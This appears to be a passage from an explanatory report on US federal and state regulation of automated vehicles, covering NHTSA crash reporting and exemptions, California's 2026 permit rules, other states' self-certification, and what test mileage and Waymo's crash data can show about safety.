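NHTSA amended the order for the third time in April 2025, effective from the reporting period that began on 16 June. Companies must still report most of the crashes they had to report before. The agency dropped some types that had rarely led to follow-up, or in which the automation was unlikely to have played a meaningful part. It also adjusted the deadlines and stopped requiring several companies to report the same crash.

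Companies also no longer have to file a monthly report when they have had no crashes. This saves paperwork, but NHTSA no longer receives a regular statement from each company that it had none.

From June to the end of 2025, NHTSA received reports of 517 alleged crashes involving automated driving systems and 787 involving level 2 systems. Readers cannot tell from these counts which kind of system is safer, because the data collected under the order do not include the number of miles each fleet drove. A report also does not mean that the automation was at fault.

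The reports are more useful as leads for investigators. NHTSA follows up on them with the companies, and it credits these follow-ups with contributing to seven formal investigations and prompting seven recalls between June 2025 and July 2026. It publishes the reports on its website and is drafting a rule to add the requirements to its permanent regulations.

### Exemptions for unusual vehicles

The federal government examines some vehicles in advance because of their equipment, not their software. Federal law generally lets a developer fit an automated driving system to an ordinary car that meets every federal standard and deploy it without asking NHTSA. A developer that removes the steering wheel, pedals or mirrors that a standard requires needs an exemption. Two robotaxis with identical software can therefore face quite different federal scrutiny if only one has a brake pedal.

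NHTSA grants "special exemptions" for purposes such as research and demonstrations. Applicants typically answer several rounds of questions before the agency issues a decision letter with conditions. Between 2016 and 2025, NHTSA granted exemptions for more than 460 imported automated vehicles, in over 360 projects across 31 states. Only imported vehicles were eligible until April 2025, which put companies that built theirs in the United States at a disadvantage. NHTSA has since opened the programme to US-built vehicles and is preparing a rule to make the change permanent.

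To sell a non-compliant vehicle or use it commercially, a company needs a "general exemption". It must show one of four things:

- Compliance would cause it substantial economic hardship, and it has tried in good faith to comply.
- The exemption would help develop or test a new safety feature that is at least as safe as the standard requires.
- The exemption would help develop a low-emission vehicle without unreasonably lowering its safety.
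- Compliance would prevent it from selling a vehicle that is at least as safe overall as vehicles that meet the standards.

Makers of automated vehicles have typically relied on at least one of the last three grounds. NHTSA must publish the application, take public comments and find that the exemption serves the public interest. This is the closest federal equivalent to a European approval authority's decision.

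General exemptions for automated vehicles have been rare. In February 2020 NHTSA granted one to a maker of small, low-speed delivery vehicles that carry no people, which allowed it to leave out the mirrors and the usual windscreen. In July 2026 it granted one to Zoox (NHTSA, *Trump’s Transportation Department Cuts Red Tape to Safely Fast-Track Automated Vehicle Innovation*). Kara Fischer, a lawyer at Holland & Knight, notes in *The Road Ahead for Driverless Vehicles* (2026) that this was the first exemption for the commercial use of robotaxis built without a steering wheel or pedals. Both exemptions allow up to 2,500 vehicles a year for two years.

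NHTSA expects that these individual exemptions may no longer be necessary once it has finished rewriting its standards for vehicles without manual controls. Companies would then face one less bureaucratic obstacle, but unless a standard for the driving itself is in force by then, the government would lose its main opportunity to review these vehicles before deployment.

### The case for waiting

NHTSA argued against early standards in a 2020 notice that sought comments on a possible safety framework. To write a performance standard, an agency must know what to measure and what minimum to require. NHTSA (2020) warned that a standard written without this knowledge might constrain the wrong thing and miss what was critical to safety. Such a standard could also create "an unreliable sense of security" and hold back better designs. At the time, no vehicle with an automated driving system was on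 sale in the United States, so the agency had no finished product on which to base a minimum.

In the notice, NHTSA proposed to focus on four functions: sensing the surroundings, recognising what is there, planning a response and carrying it out. It expected to combine engineering measures, such as tests and thresholds, with process measures, such as systematic ways of finding and reducing risks during design. It could introduce these measures in stages, starting with guidance or consumer information and moving to compulsory disclosure or full federal standards if needed.

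Experience with UN Regulation No. 157 partly supports this caution. Its original limit of 60 km/h tied manufacturers to a narrow kind of product, but the treaty's parties revised the rule after two years.

The risk of measuring the wrong thing is a reason not to set performance standards early, but it is a much weaker reason to leave disclosure voluntary, because requiring developers to publish a self-assessment doesn't lock them into any design. NHTSA listed mandatory disclosure as a separate option in its notice, and its crash-reporting order has since shown that it can demand information without first defining good driving.

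The National Transportation Safety Board, the federal body that investigates transport accidents, has recommended that NHTSA make the self-assessments compulsory and evaluate each one. Its chair, Jennifer Homendy, argued in the 2024 consultation that "simply extending the collection period is insufficient". NHTSA declined to do either, answering that its policy was voluntary and that the assessments were meant to inform the public and the states without requiring federal approval.

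The board's first recommendation would stop weak developers from staying silent, but they could still publish twelve uninformative paragraphs. Its second recommendation is meant to address that. However, officials would need some criterion for judging whether an assessment is adequate, which brings back part of the problem that NHTSA described in 2020.

### AV STEP

NHTSA next proposed having outside experts examine how a company had satisfied itself that its system was safe. It set out the proposal, known as AV STEP, in *ADS-Equipped Vehicle Safety, Transparency, and Evaluation Program* (January 2025).

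Participation would have been voluntary. An applicant would have needed a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. An independent body with relevant expertise would have assessed the safety case and checked whether the applicant conformed to industry standards. NHTSA would then have reviewed the application and set conditions. Participants would have had to report to the agency periodically and after certain events, and NHTSA planned to publish much of what it received.

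The proposal had one level for prototypes supervised by trained staff who intervene when necessary, and another for vehicles that drive without such a backup. It also offered a new route to exemptions.

Even so, admission would have meant much less than type approval. It would have meant that NHTSA believed the company had followed well-documented engineering processes and had the resources to deal with safety concerns. The agency said that admission would not be "an assurance of safety", because existing tests could not provide one.

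NHTSA withdrew the proposal in late June 2026. According to Crowell & Moring's *NHTSA Proposes Updates to Federal Brake Standards for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), the main reason was that too few companies were expected to volunteer. The agency had wanted to oversee a substantial share of automated driving, but industry comments suggested that participation would be "minimal". The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, a carmakers' association, thought it highly likely that the reporting burden would outweigh the benefits for most potential applicants. Commenters also raised concerns about the independent assessor, which NHTSA had regarded as essential, and disagreed about how the programme should fit with state rules.

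The National Safety Council, a non-profit safety group, by contrast wanted the programme to be compulsory. The companies' reluctance is understandable, because they could already deploy compliant vehicles without NHTSA's permission. For many of them, joining AV STEP meant extra work in return for a public sign of good conduct. Such a voluntary programme can't require much more than its participants would willingly disclose anyway.

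When NHTSA withdrew AV STEP, it pointed to other progress: wider access to special exemptions, a faster process for general exemptions and a streamlined crash-reporting order. As the agency describes them, none of these requires an independent assessment of a company's safety case.

### Federal rules and bills in late 2026

In January 2025 NHTSA still held that standards would be premature because the data, methods and metrics for them did not exist. In March 2026 it announced that it was starting work on performance requirements. In July it announced a three-year, $5 million consortium with an affiliate of SAE International to gather data for them, which suggests that a finished standard is not close.

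The Office of Management and Budget classes the planned rule as "deregulatory", even though it would be the first federal test of how software drives. The entry for the rule describes it as a uniform alternative to differing state requirements.

The Department of Transportation published a national strategy for automated vehicles on 3 September 2026. In it, the department promises "the first safety standards for automated vehicle competency", according to its *Trump’s Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Unveils New National AV Strategy*. Fischer points out that the strategy creates no new binding obligations and leaves the division of authority between the federal government and the states unchanged. She regards the planned standards as a possible first step towards formal certification of automated driving systems.

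NHTSA is also preparing a successor to the 2017 guidance, and it too will be voluntary. Fischer expects it to cover remote operation, software updates, interactions with emergency services and safety management systems.

The United States voted in June 2026 for the global technical regulation on automated driving. NHTSA had sought comments on a draft that required a safety case, a safety management system and monitoring after deployment. The vote doesn't make those requirements American law, and the September strategy aims to win recognition for self-certification in foreign markets.

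Broader change would need an act of Congress. Representative Latta's SELF DRIVE Act would create rules for the design, construction and performance of automated vehicles and encourage their testing and deployment (text from Bill Sponsor). In a July 2026 letter quoted by Holland & Knight (2026), Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy asked Congress for higher limits on deployment and a voluntary pilot programme that would override state laws, but also for compulsory safety management systems and national data-sharing. Relief from state laws would give companies a stronger reason to volunteer than AV STEP did.

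## What do US states require before a permit?

California requires separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one and commercial deployment. Since April 2026, its officials have had to review a structured safety argument at each stage. Texas, Arizona and Nevada rely mainly on each company's own declaration that its vehicles are fit for the road.

### California's earlier rules

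California passed its law on autonomous vehicles in 2012, and its Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issued testing rules in 2014. The rules relied mainly on a trained person behind the wheel for safety. Companies had to register each car and driver with the state, give the drivers defensive-driving training and carry $5 million in insurance, according to Autoblog (2014). A one-year permit for 10 vehicles and 20 drivers cost $150.

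The other two stages date from April 2018. PropertyCasualty360's *California DMV approves driverless testing and public use rules for autonomous vehicles* (2018) reported that companies could then apply to test cars with nobody in the driver's seat, and to let the public use self-driving cars.

California's 2018 rules relied heavily on certifications by the manufacturer, and many of these remain in the current deployment rules, Article 3.8 of the California DMV's *Order to Adopt*. The manufacturer certifies that it has notified local authorities, that the system is designed to obey traffic law, and that the vehicle cannot drive itself outside its operational design domain. It also certifies that it has tested the vehicles and "is satisfied" that they are safe and, for a driverless vehicle, that there is a communication link to remote staff. These declarations resemble federal self-certification,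 although the DMV can refuse the permit.

### The trouble with disengagement reports

Companies that tested in California also had to report disengagements, meaning times when autonomous mode was switched off. Journalists often used these reports to rank companies by how far their cars drove between disengagements.

The ranking could easily mislead. Suppose one company tests in central San Francisco and tells its drivers to take over whenever they feel unsure, while another tests on quiet suburban streets and tells its drivers to wait. The second company will report fewer disengagements even if its software is worse. A company that cares about its ranking also has a reason to discourage its drivers from intervening.

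The DMV proposed to expand these reports in 2025, and the industry opposed it. According to California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons*, which explains the 2026 rules, the department dropped the reports because they "did not provide meaningful safety insights". They had mixed real failures with routine and precautionary interventions. Companies that test must now report the following every month:

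- system failures, when a test driver takes over because a malfunction stops the system from driving reliably;
- immobilisations, when a driverless vehicle gets stuck in a traffic lane and somebody has to retrieve it or drive it away;
- hard braking at more than 5 m/s² for at least half a second, on roads with a speed limit of 35 mph (56 km/h) or higher, if the vehicle loses at least 3 m/s;
- miles driven in autonomous mode.

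After deployment, companies report failures, immobilisations and miles every quarter. The mileage figures are an improvement on the federal crash reports, which lack them. In a braking report, the company must name the object the system reacted to or state that the system recognised none, which would suggest needless braking. In an immobilisation report, it must state whether the vehicle blocked an emergency vehicle, stopped on rail tracks or got stuck close to others from the same fleet.

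The failure reports still depend on the company's judgement. If the software misreads a cyclist's path and the test driver brakes, the company has to decide whether the software malfunctioned or the driver was being cautious.

### The three stages since April 2026

On 28 April 2026, California's DMV adopted new rules that allow autonomous trucks of 10,001 pounds (about 4.5 tonnes) or more, which the state had banned. The DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) describes the rules as the most comprehensive in the country.

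In California, a company starts with a permit to test with a safety driver. Article 3.7 of the California DMV's *Order to Adopt* requires it to first test the vehicles in controlled conditions that resemble the intended roads, and to show that it can pay $5 million in damages. Test drivers must have held a valid licence for three years and have no more than one violation point, no at-fault crash that hurt anyone and no drink- or drug-driving conviction in the past ten years. California's requirements are therefore more precise for the human supervisor than for the software.

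Before removing the safety driver, the company must have driven 50,000 miles (about 80,000 km) in autonomous mode throughout the operational design domain. It must submit its mileage, along with the previous year's crash reports, system failures and hard-braking events. It must also publish a plan that tells police, fire and ambulance crews how to approach, disable and move the vehicle. Members of the public may ride in test vehicles, but the company may not accept any payment for the ride.

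Commercial deployment requires another 50,000 miles, this time under the driverless permit. A car that needs a driver on standby, such as a level 3 car, skips the driverless stage and qualifies for deployment after 50,000 miles with a test driver. Shuttles with a top speed of 20 to 25 mph need only 10,000 miles per phase.

Heavy trucks need 500,000 miles in each phase. The law firm Covington calculates that a driverless truck must therefore cover at least a million miles before deployment, 200,000 of them in California. The manufacturer can drive the rest in other states if it submits the same reports and the conditions are the same or comparable.

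A deployed vehicle must carry a recorder that stores sensor data from at least the 30 seconds before a collision. The DMV can ask for this data, along with camera footage that shows how the system tracked the objects around the vehicle. Investigators could learn much more from these records than from the recorder that UN Regulation No. 157 requires.

### What the DMV reviews

At each stage the applicant must now describe its safety case. The description must cover malfunctions, hazards that arise without a malfunction, cybersecurity, day-to-day operation and "artificial intelligence safety", by which the DMV means the risks unique to machine learning. It must also address 14 topics, such as testing, remote assistance, misuse and the response to a crash. For remote assistance, the applicant must give the average and maximum delay between the vehicle and the assistant, and explain how it tested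 that operations remain safe despite the delay.

These topics overlap with the 12 in NHTSA's voluntary self-assessment, but an applicant in California must address them, and must sign its plans and reports for a deployment permit under penalty of perjury. However, the public may see only a redacted version.

DMV staff review the substance of the application and may consult outside experts. The DMV must be satisfied that the system "does not pose an unreasonable risk" of accident, death or injury before it grants a deployment permit. For driverless vehicles, it must also give public notice and wait 30 days before approving the application. A company the DMV turns down can ask for a hearing.

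Covington points out that the rules do not define "unreasonable risk". California has no benchmark like the competent and careful driver in UN Regulation No. 157, so a great deal depends on the reviewers' expertise and their confidence to refuse a well-prepared applicant.

The DMV also does not test the vehicles itself. When members of the public called for stricter controls, it declined to run its own tests because they would rely on a "driver centric enforcement model". It prefers to examine how the company established that the whole system is safe. This is a reasonable way to judge a large engineering project, but it means reviewers rely mainly on the company's data to assess driving performance.

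### Objections from industry and the public

The California DMV received 80 written comments on its first draft and heard 30 speakers at a hearing in San Francisco in June 2025. It replied in its *Final Statement of Reasons*.

James Kaen, a member of the public, wanted a single permit with milestones and fewer required miles for companies with a proven record, to avoid delays that keep transport expensive. The DMV answered that a single permit would make it harder to adapt the conditions as the technology and the area of operation change. It also said that it had based the minimum mileage on industry data and its own experience, to ensure that it had enough evidence before allowing driverless operation.

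The truck developer Aurora argued that mileage is not a reliable sign of safety and that the safety case is better evidence. The DMV agreed that the safety case was critical but kept the mileage requirement because it also wanted proof of experience in real traffic. Aurora's point is fair if the miles are easy, which is presumably why the rules require companies to drive them throughout the intended domain.

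Other residents proposed a "strike system", under which a company with more than three accidents would face a public hearing and possible suspension. The DMV called this too rigid. A fixed limit would be crude, because a large fleet will eventually be hit from behind more than three times through no fault of its own. The DMV can instead act on a single serious incident, but the public has no fixed threshold for when to expect action.

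Aurora and Daimler Truck also opposed a ban on heavy trucks using local roads with speed limits of 25 mph or less. The DMV kept the ban to protect residential streets and school zones, but allowed trucks to use these roads on a direct route between depots, warehouses and similar places. It also dropped a requirement to list every road the trucks would use.

Industry won several other concessions:

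- The first draft called for a complete safety case with its evidence. The final rules require only a description of the case and of how the evidence supports it, because the DMV accepted that the full evidence could be "highly technical and voluminous".
- Companies do not have to send in a revised safety case within ten business days of every material change.
- The draft gave companies 72 hours to answer a preliminary query about an incident and ten days to answer a fuller request. They now have to make a good-faith effort within a reasonable time, though the DMV can set a shorter deadline if it suspects an imminent hazard.

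As a result, the DMV will receive less information automatically and must know when to ask for more.

Daniel Goff of the truck developer Kodiak welcomed California's rules for allowing innovation while "ensuring strong state oversight is in place", according to Transport Topics' *California Clears Way for Heavy-Duty Autonomous Trucks*. Covington's lawyers report that the Teamsters, a union that represents many lorry drivers, have vowed to take legal action, and that leading state and federal politicians have promised to overturn the rules. The lawyers also think federal law may override some of the equipment requirements, such as the two-way voice device.

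### Police notices, emergency calls and suspensions

A police officer who sees a driverless car run a red light has no driver to ticket. Since July 2026, California officers have been able to issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" to the manufacturer, which must forward it to the DMV within 72 hours, or 24 hours if the officer marks it as urgent. The notice carries no fine and matters mainly as evidence, because the DMV can respond by demanding video and sensor data or restricting the permit.

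The manufacturer must also run an emergency telephone line whose staff answer first responders within 30 seconds and understand the vehicle's situation. The staff must be able to immobilise the vehicle, move it as directed or let an emergency official move it. If officials declare an emergency zone, the manufacturer has two minutes to direct its fleet to leave or avoid the area.

When something goes wrong, the DMV can cut the number of vehicles, the area or the hours, exclude certain weather or road types, or require a human on board. It can also suspend or revoke the permit. It normally gives 15 days' notice for a testing permit and 30 for a deployment permit, but it can act at once against an imminent hazard, as it did against the robotaxi company Cruise in 2023. It can also suspend a deployment permit immediately if the company has misrepresented safety information. A company can request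 a hearing after an immediate suspension, but its vehicles stay off the road in the meantime.

### A second permit for passengers

A company with a DMV permit still needs any other licence its business requires. A robotaxi company, for example, also needs permission from the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates companies that carry passengers for hire. Covington notes that the April 2026 rules left the Commission's requirements unchanged.

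Under the framework that the Commission adopted in 2020, the company must hold the corresponding DMV permit and a carrier permit. Before it charges for driverless rides, it must also submit a passenger safety plan that covers problems a human driver would otherwise handle, such as helping passengers find the right car or get out safely. The DMV's permission to deploy driverless cars therefore does not by itself allow a company to sell rides in them. Truck operators, and carmakers that sell to private owners, do not need the Commission's permit for those activities.

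### Texas, Arizona and Nevada

Texas used to let driverless vehicles operate commercially without a specific authorisation. In 2025, the Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 2807* created an authorisation for companies that carry goods or passengers without a human driver. This authorisation became compulsory on 28 May 2026, according to the Texas DMV's *Automated Vehicles Regulatory Program*.

In Texas, the operator or manufacturer must state in writing that each vehicle is registered and insured, can obey traffic law, has a recording device, complies with federal law and can bring itself to a safe stop if the system fails. The company must separately certify that it has given the Department of Public Safety a plan for first responders. If the application is complete, the Texas Department of Motor Vehicles "shall approve" it. The law requires no minimum mileage, test results or safety case, and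 the authorisation does not expire.

Enforcement in Texas also relies on the company's own certification. If the department finds that a vehicle is unsafe and has caused or is likely to cause serious injury, it must first notify the company and allow a reasonable period for correction. The company can end the matter by fixing the problem, certifying that it has done so and explaining how. If it doesn't, the department issues a decision, but a suspension takes effect only after the company has had ten days to request a review and the department has had another ten to complete it.

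The department can suspend an authorisation immediately if the company fails to update its paperwork, but this law gives it no equivalent power when a vehicle is dangerous. Texas is stricter than California in one respect, because its police can issue an ordinary traffic citation to the vehicle's owner or authorised operator. Since June 2026 the public has also been able to report serious safety concerns online, according to Texas DMV's *Texas Begins Enforcement of Commercial Automated Vehicle Requirements* (2026).

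Before a company operates without a human driver, Arizona's 2021 statute requires it to give the state's Department of Transportation a written statement and a plan for interacting with the police. The statement covers much the same points as in Texas: federal standards, traffic law, a safe stop after a failure, registration and insurance. Nevada's 2017 law also relies on the manufacturer's certification, but a company that wants to carry paying passengers needs a permit from the Nevada Transportation Authority.

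| State | What the company submits | Who reviews it | Who can stop operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | Test mileage and operating data, a description of the safety case, certifications and a first responder plan; also a passenger safety plan for paid driverless rides | The DMV, with outside experts if it wishes; the Public Utilities Commission for passenger services | The DMV, at once if there is an imminent hazard; the Commission for passenger services |
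| Texas | A written statement about the vehicles and confirmation that it has filed a first responder plan | The Texas DMV, which checks that the application is complete | The Texas DMV, after notice and a chance to correct the problem |
| Arizona | A written statement and a police interaction plan | The Department of Transportation receives the statement; no technical review | The Department of Transportation |
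| Nevada | The manufacturer's certification and proof of insurance; also a permit application for passenger services | The Nevada DMV; the Nevada Transportation Authority for passenger services | The Nevada DMV; the Transportation Authority for passenger services |

### Is California's permit a type approval?

California's permit shares the central feature of type approval, which is that an official examines evidence before deployment and can refuse permission. The permit also applies to particular vehicle models, and the company needs approval to add another. The resemblance is closest for privately owned level 3 cars. The manufacturer holds the permit for every copy of the car, and owners may use the automated system only while that permit remains valid.

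Under UN Regulation No. 157, the approval authority or its technical service sees the car drive, whereas a Californian reviewer reads the manufacturer's account of its own tests. Federal self-certification still covers the brakes and other regulated equipment, since the applicant only has to certify that the vehicle meets the federal standards or show that it has an exemption.

For a robotaxi fleet, the permit works more like an operating licence. It depends on insurance, trained remote staff and an emergency telephone line as well as on the software, and the DMV can limit how many cars the company runs and at what hours. A European approval authority approves a design and would not normally set such limits.

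The permit is also valid only in California. A company that holds one must still file its statement in Texas, and a Texas authorisation does not shorten the process in California. California does accept miles driven on comparable roads in other states, for up to 400,000 of the 500,000 miles that a heavy truck needs in each phase. Its own officials judge that evidence, whereas the 1958 Agreement requires countries to accept one another's decisions.

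## How much do the required tests and miles prove?

California's test miles and the UN road test for lane keeping systems can expose a bad automated driver, but neither can show that serious crashes are rare. Human drivers have so few serious crashes per mile that a system could have them far more often and still complete either test without one.

### What a clean record rules out

Suppose a system has F crashes per mile. Its chance of completing one mile without a crash is 1 − F, and its chance of completing n miles is (1 − F)ⁿ. When F is small, this is very close to e^(−nF). To find the highest rate that is still plausible after a clean record, statisticians usually set this chance at 5%:

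e^(−nF) = 0.05, so F = −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3 / n

A system with a crash rate above 3/n per mile has less than a 5% chance of driving n miles without a crash. The same bound applies to deaths, injuries or any other event.

California requires a car to drive 50,000 miles in each phase of testing, so the bound is 6 events per 100,000 miles. American roads had 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles in 2025, according to NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic* (2026). Judging by mileage alone, a car that finishes a phase without killing anyone could therefore still have a death rate about 5,500 times the human one. Nobody seriously expects a robotaxi to be that dangerous, but the mileage can't rule it out, so other evidence has to. The 500,000 miles required of heavy trucks only lower the multiple to about 550. In the first phase, a safety driver is also on board to prevent crashes, so the results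 reflect the combined performance of the system and the driver.

The UN road test is much shorter. If the authority ends it after 16 hours, a car driving at 130 km/h throughout would cover 2,080 km, or about 1,290 miles. Covering that distance without an event rules out only event rates above roughly one every 430 miles.

### 275 million miles

The same formula gives the distance needed to match human drivers. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a report from the research organisation RAND, used an exact version of it. At such low rates it is practically the same as

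n = −ln(1 − C) / F

where C is the level of confidence and F is now the human rate. With 95% confidence and the 2013 rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, n is 3.00 / 0.0000000109, or 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need about 12.5 years.

At the 2025 fatality rate, the required distance is 272 million miles. NHTSA's *Traffic Safety Facts Crash Stats* (2026) puts the rate for the first quarter of 2026 at 0.99 deaths per 100 million miles, which would raise the distance to 303 million miles, though one quarter is a poor guide to a whole year. The required distance increases as human drivers get safer. Both figures assume that nobody dies during the test. After one death, the fleet would need about 431 million miles to support the same claim at the 2025 rate.

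Measuring the death rate takes more miles than showing that it is below a limit. Estimating it to within 20% requires (1.96 / 0.2)² = 96 recorded deaths. Kalra and Paddock calculate that a fleet as safe as human drivers would have to drive 8.8 billion miles to record that many, which would take the same 100 cars about 400 years.

Less severe events are more common, so it takes fewer miles to test how often a system has them. To show that it does no worse than the 2013 rates of 77 reported injuries and 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles, a system would need to drive about 3.9 million miles without an injury, or 1.6 million without a crash. These distances are still 78 and 32 times California's requirement for a car.

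### Why short tests can still be informative

Testers can stage dangerous situations on a track instead of waiting for them to occur in traffic. Suppose a dangerous cut-in happens once every 5,000 miles of ordinary driving. By staging 50 cut-ins, testers can expose the system to as many as it would meet in 250,000 miles, and they can choose particularly difficult ones.

These tests check specific claims and do not estimate a crash rate. If a manufacturer declares that its system stops for a stationary motorcycle and the car hits the dummy, that one run disproves the claim. A pass is weaker evidence, but it shows that the system can stop under the conditions tested. RAND made the same distinction in written testimony, saying that a road test can show that an automated vehicle has basic driving skills but cannot assess its safety performance.

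*The Application of Driver Models in the Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2023), a survey, notes that the European Union has set a target for accidents per hour, but that it is difficult to prove that a given system meets it. The survey presents the comparison with a careful driver in UN Regulation No. 157 as a response to this difficulty.

But even a perfect score in one scenario leaves a good deal of uncertainty. In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (2026), the driving software Autoware Universe had no collisions in 108 cut-in runs (36 cases, each run three times). The researchers classed its minimum time to collision as "ultra-conservative" in 98 of them. If the runs were a random sample of dangerous cut-ins, the 3/n rule would still allow a collision in one out of 36. If one such cut-in occurred every 5,000 miles, cut-ins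 alone could cause a crash every 180,000 miles, about three times the overall human rate of reported crashes. The cases were chosen rather than randomly sampled, so this is only a rough guide, but it shows why authorities also need the manufacturer's analysis and simulations.

California's test miles are more useful for measuring common events. If a car brakes hard once every 1,000 miles, 50,000 miles will produce about 50 examples, enough to estimate the rate to within about 28%. Reviewers can see whether the rate is falling, but they still have to judge how closely hard braking relates to crashes, because a car that brakes early and often may be cautious or may be reacting to things that aren't there.

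### Do the model drivers behave like careful people?

Scenario tests also need a sensible pass mark. For lane keeping systems, the pass mark comes partly from the regulation's two driver models. If those models represent poor driving, a system can match them and still be unsafe.

Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman (2024), in *Validation of human benchmark models for Automated Driving System approval*, tested both models on real near-crashes from SHRP2, an American project that recorded the everyday driving of more than 3,000 volunteers over two years. Of 685 cut-in events, they reviewed 209 and kept 38 that they could reconstruct in enough detail. They left out events in which the driver was distracted or steered away, because both models represent an attentive driver who can only brake.

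For each event, the researchers worked out the other car's path from video. They then removed the human driver's reaction, so that the simulated car continued at a constant speed, and used each model to determine when and how hard it braked. The other car followed its original path whatever the simulated car did. If the simulated car had not reacted at all, 24 of the 38 events would have ended in a crash.

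| | Human drivers | Performance model 1 | Performance model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Events with a braking response | 38 | 34 | 38 |
| Median start of braking, compared with the human | – | 0.5 seconds later | 0.7 seconds earlier |
| Braked while the other car was still fully in its own lane | 63% | 35% | 71% |
| Crashes | 0 | 3 | 0 |

Model 1 braked later than the human driver in 27 of the 34 events in which it reacted, and crashed in three of them. All three involved a car that moved sideways quickly. The model does not brake until the other car has left its normal range of wandering and the time to collision is below two seconds, and its 1.15-second delay is the same however urgent the situation is. Human drivers seem to respond to how fast the other car is moving sideways.

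Model 2 avoided every crash but may be too cautious to represent a human. In five events it braked more than two seconds before the real driver did, and in one it reacted to a car two lanes away. An earlier study by its developers, using drone recordings of ordinary motorway traffic, also found that the model often braked for cars that never left their lane. An authority that used model 2 as the benchmark might count a collision as preventable when even a careful person could not have avoided it.

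The humans' perfect record in this comparison is largely a result of selection, because all 38 events were near-crashes. This probably matters little, since only three of the original 685 events were crashes. Three crashes in 34 events are also too few to give a precise failure rate for model 1, and the events took place on American roads. The drivers were fairly young (66% were under 35), and SHRP2 mostly detected near-crashes through hard braking, so it would often have missed people who saw the danger early and slowed gently. Olleja and colleagues therefore think their drivers were closer to average drivers, or somewhat worse ones, than to "competent and careful" ones. That makes the result for model 1 more damaging, because a careful driver should have braked before these people did.

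Olleja and colleagues published a peer-reviewed version in *Accident Analysis and Prevention* in 2025. Later research has mostly addressed other questions. *Scenario-based assessment of automated driving systems* (2024) criticises the regulation for reducing traffic scenarios to a particular set of parameters without further consideration, and compares how the driver models perform in real and simplified versions of the same scenarios. Vass, Mattas and colleagues (2026) found that model 2 works well for sorting staged cut-ins by difficulty. This helps authorities plan track tests but doesn't show that the model brakes when a careful person would.

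The practical damage is limited because the models are only guidance and a binding formula also covers cut-ins. But the formula's 0.72-second visibility condition may exclude the quickest cut-ins, which model 1 handled worst.

### Waymo's record

The strongest evidence about how safely automated vehicles drive was collected after deployment, and most of it concerns the robotaxi company Waymo. The latest peer-reviewed comparison appears to be *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which covers 56.7 million miles with nobody behind the wheel. According to eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good*, the study found 85% fewer suspected serious injuries and 96% fewer crashes at intersections than with human drivers.

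Waymo has since applied the same methods to 271.3 million miles, up to June 2026. It bases its human benchmark on police crash records and mileage from the same areas, giving more weight to the districts where its cars drive most. The benchmark covers passenger vehicles on surface streets, not motorways. Waymo also raises the human figure for injury crashes, because about 32% of them are not reported to the police.

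The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety provides an independent check. In *Rise of the machines*, a preprint submitted to a journal, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) used federal crash reports from July 2021 to December 2024. Robotaxi companies had to report even a scraped bumper, so the researchers read each description and kept only the crashes for which a reasonable person would have called the police, including doubtful cases. This left 64 crashes for driverless Waymo cars in about 50 million miles.

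| Source | Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teoh and colleagues, 50 million miles | Police-reportable | 1.28 | 4.06 | 68% lower |
| Teoh and colleagues, 50 million miles | Any injury | 0.28 | 1.49 | 81% lower |
| Waymo, 271.3 million miles | Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% lower |
| Waymo, 271.3 million miles | Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% lower |
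| Waymo, 271.3 million miles | Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% lower |

Gaps this large are very unlikely to be due to chance. In the institute's study, the 95% confidence interval for the overall reduction runs from 60% to 75%. Waymo's figures imply about three crashes causing serious injury or death, where human drivers would have had about 58.

These rates also show how little a permit's mileage requirement can reveal. A driver with the human injury-crash rate in Waymo's data would have an 83% chance of completing California's 50,000-mile test without such a crash. At Waymo's own rate, the chance would be 97%, so both would usually finish without one.

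### Objections to the comparison

Waymo's total is now almost exactly the 272 million miles in the Kalra and Paddock calculation, but this doesn't settle the question of deaths because the calculation requires miles without a death. Waymo does not report fatal crashes separately because it considers its mileage too low for a statistically significant comparison. Teoh and colleagues found no fatal Waymo crashes in the 50 million miles they studied, but they would have expected only about one at the human rate in the same areas.

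The size of the benefit depends on the benchmark. For San Francisco, Waymo uses a human rate of 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while the institute uses 1.27. The institute's area includes Oakland and other places where Waymo did not drive, and its figure is not corrected for unreported crashes. Waymo does much better than the human benchmark on both measures, by 90% and 76% respectively, but a city-level percentage is clearly less precise than it looks.

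About half of the driverless Waymo cars in the institute's crash sample were empty, so fewer people were at risk of injury. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, looked at driverless crashes across US operators and estimated that empty cars account for about 42% of the apparent difference in how often a crash injures someone. Waymo replies, fairly convincingly, that it also counts injuries outside its cars, and that airbag deployments, which do not depend on whether anyone is inside, have fallen by a similar amount.

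Quartz (2026) reports another objection, that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance. The benchmark partly corrects for location, but not for time of day, and the cities in the data have little snow. The results therefore support a claim about Waymo in these places, but provide little evidence about a new city or another company.

Comparing Waymo with the average driver is also a less demanding test than the "competent and careful" standard in UN Regulation No. 157. Waymo has compared its system with a model of an attentive, sober driver in simulation. But its road record can't show whether it meets the UN standard, because there are no mileage records for competent and careful drivers.

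The mileage figures come from Waymo, and most other robotaxi companies publish little or nothing. Jang avoided this problem by comparing the mix of crash types, which doesn't require mileage data. Single-vehicle crashes and crashes while turning across another vehicle's path made up a smaller share of driverless vehicles' crashes. In the more serious rear-end crashes, driverless vehicles struck another vehicle about 12 times for every 100 times they were struck. But a company's vehicles could have a reassuring mix of crash types and still crash far too often.

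### What is known about approved lane keeping systems?

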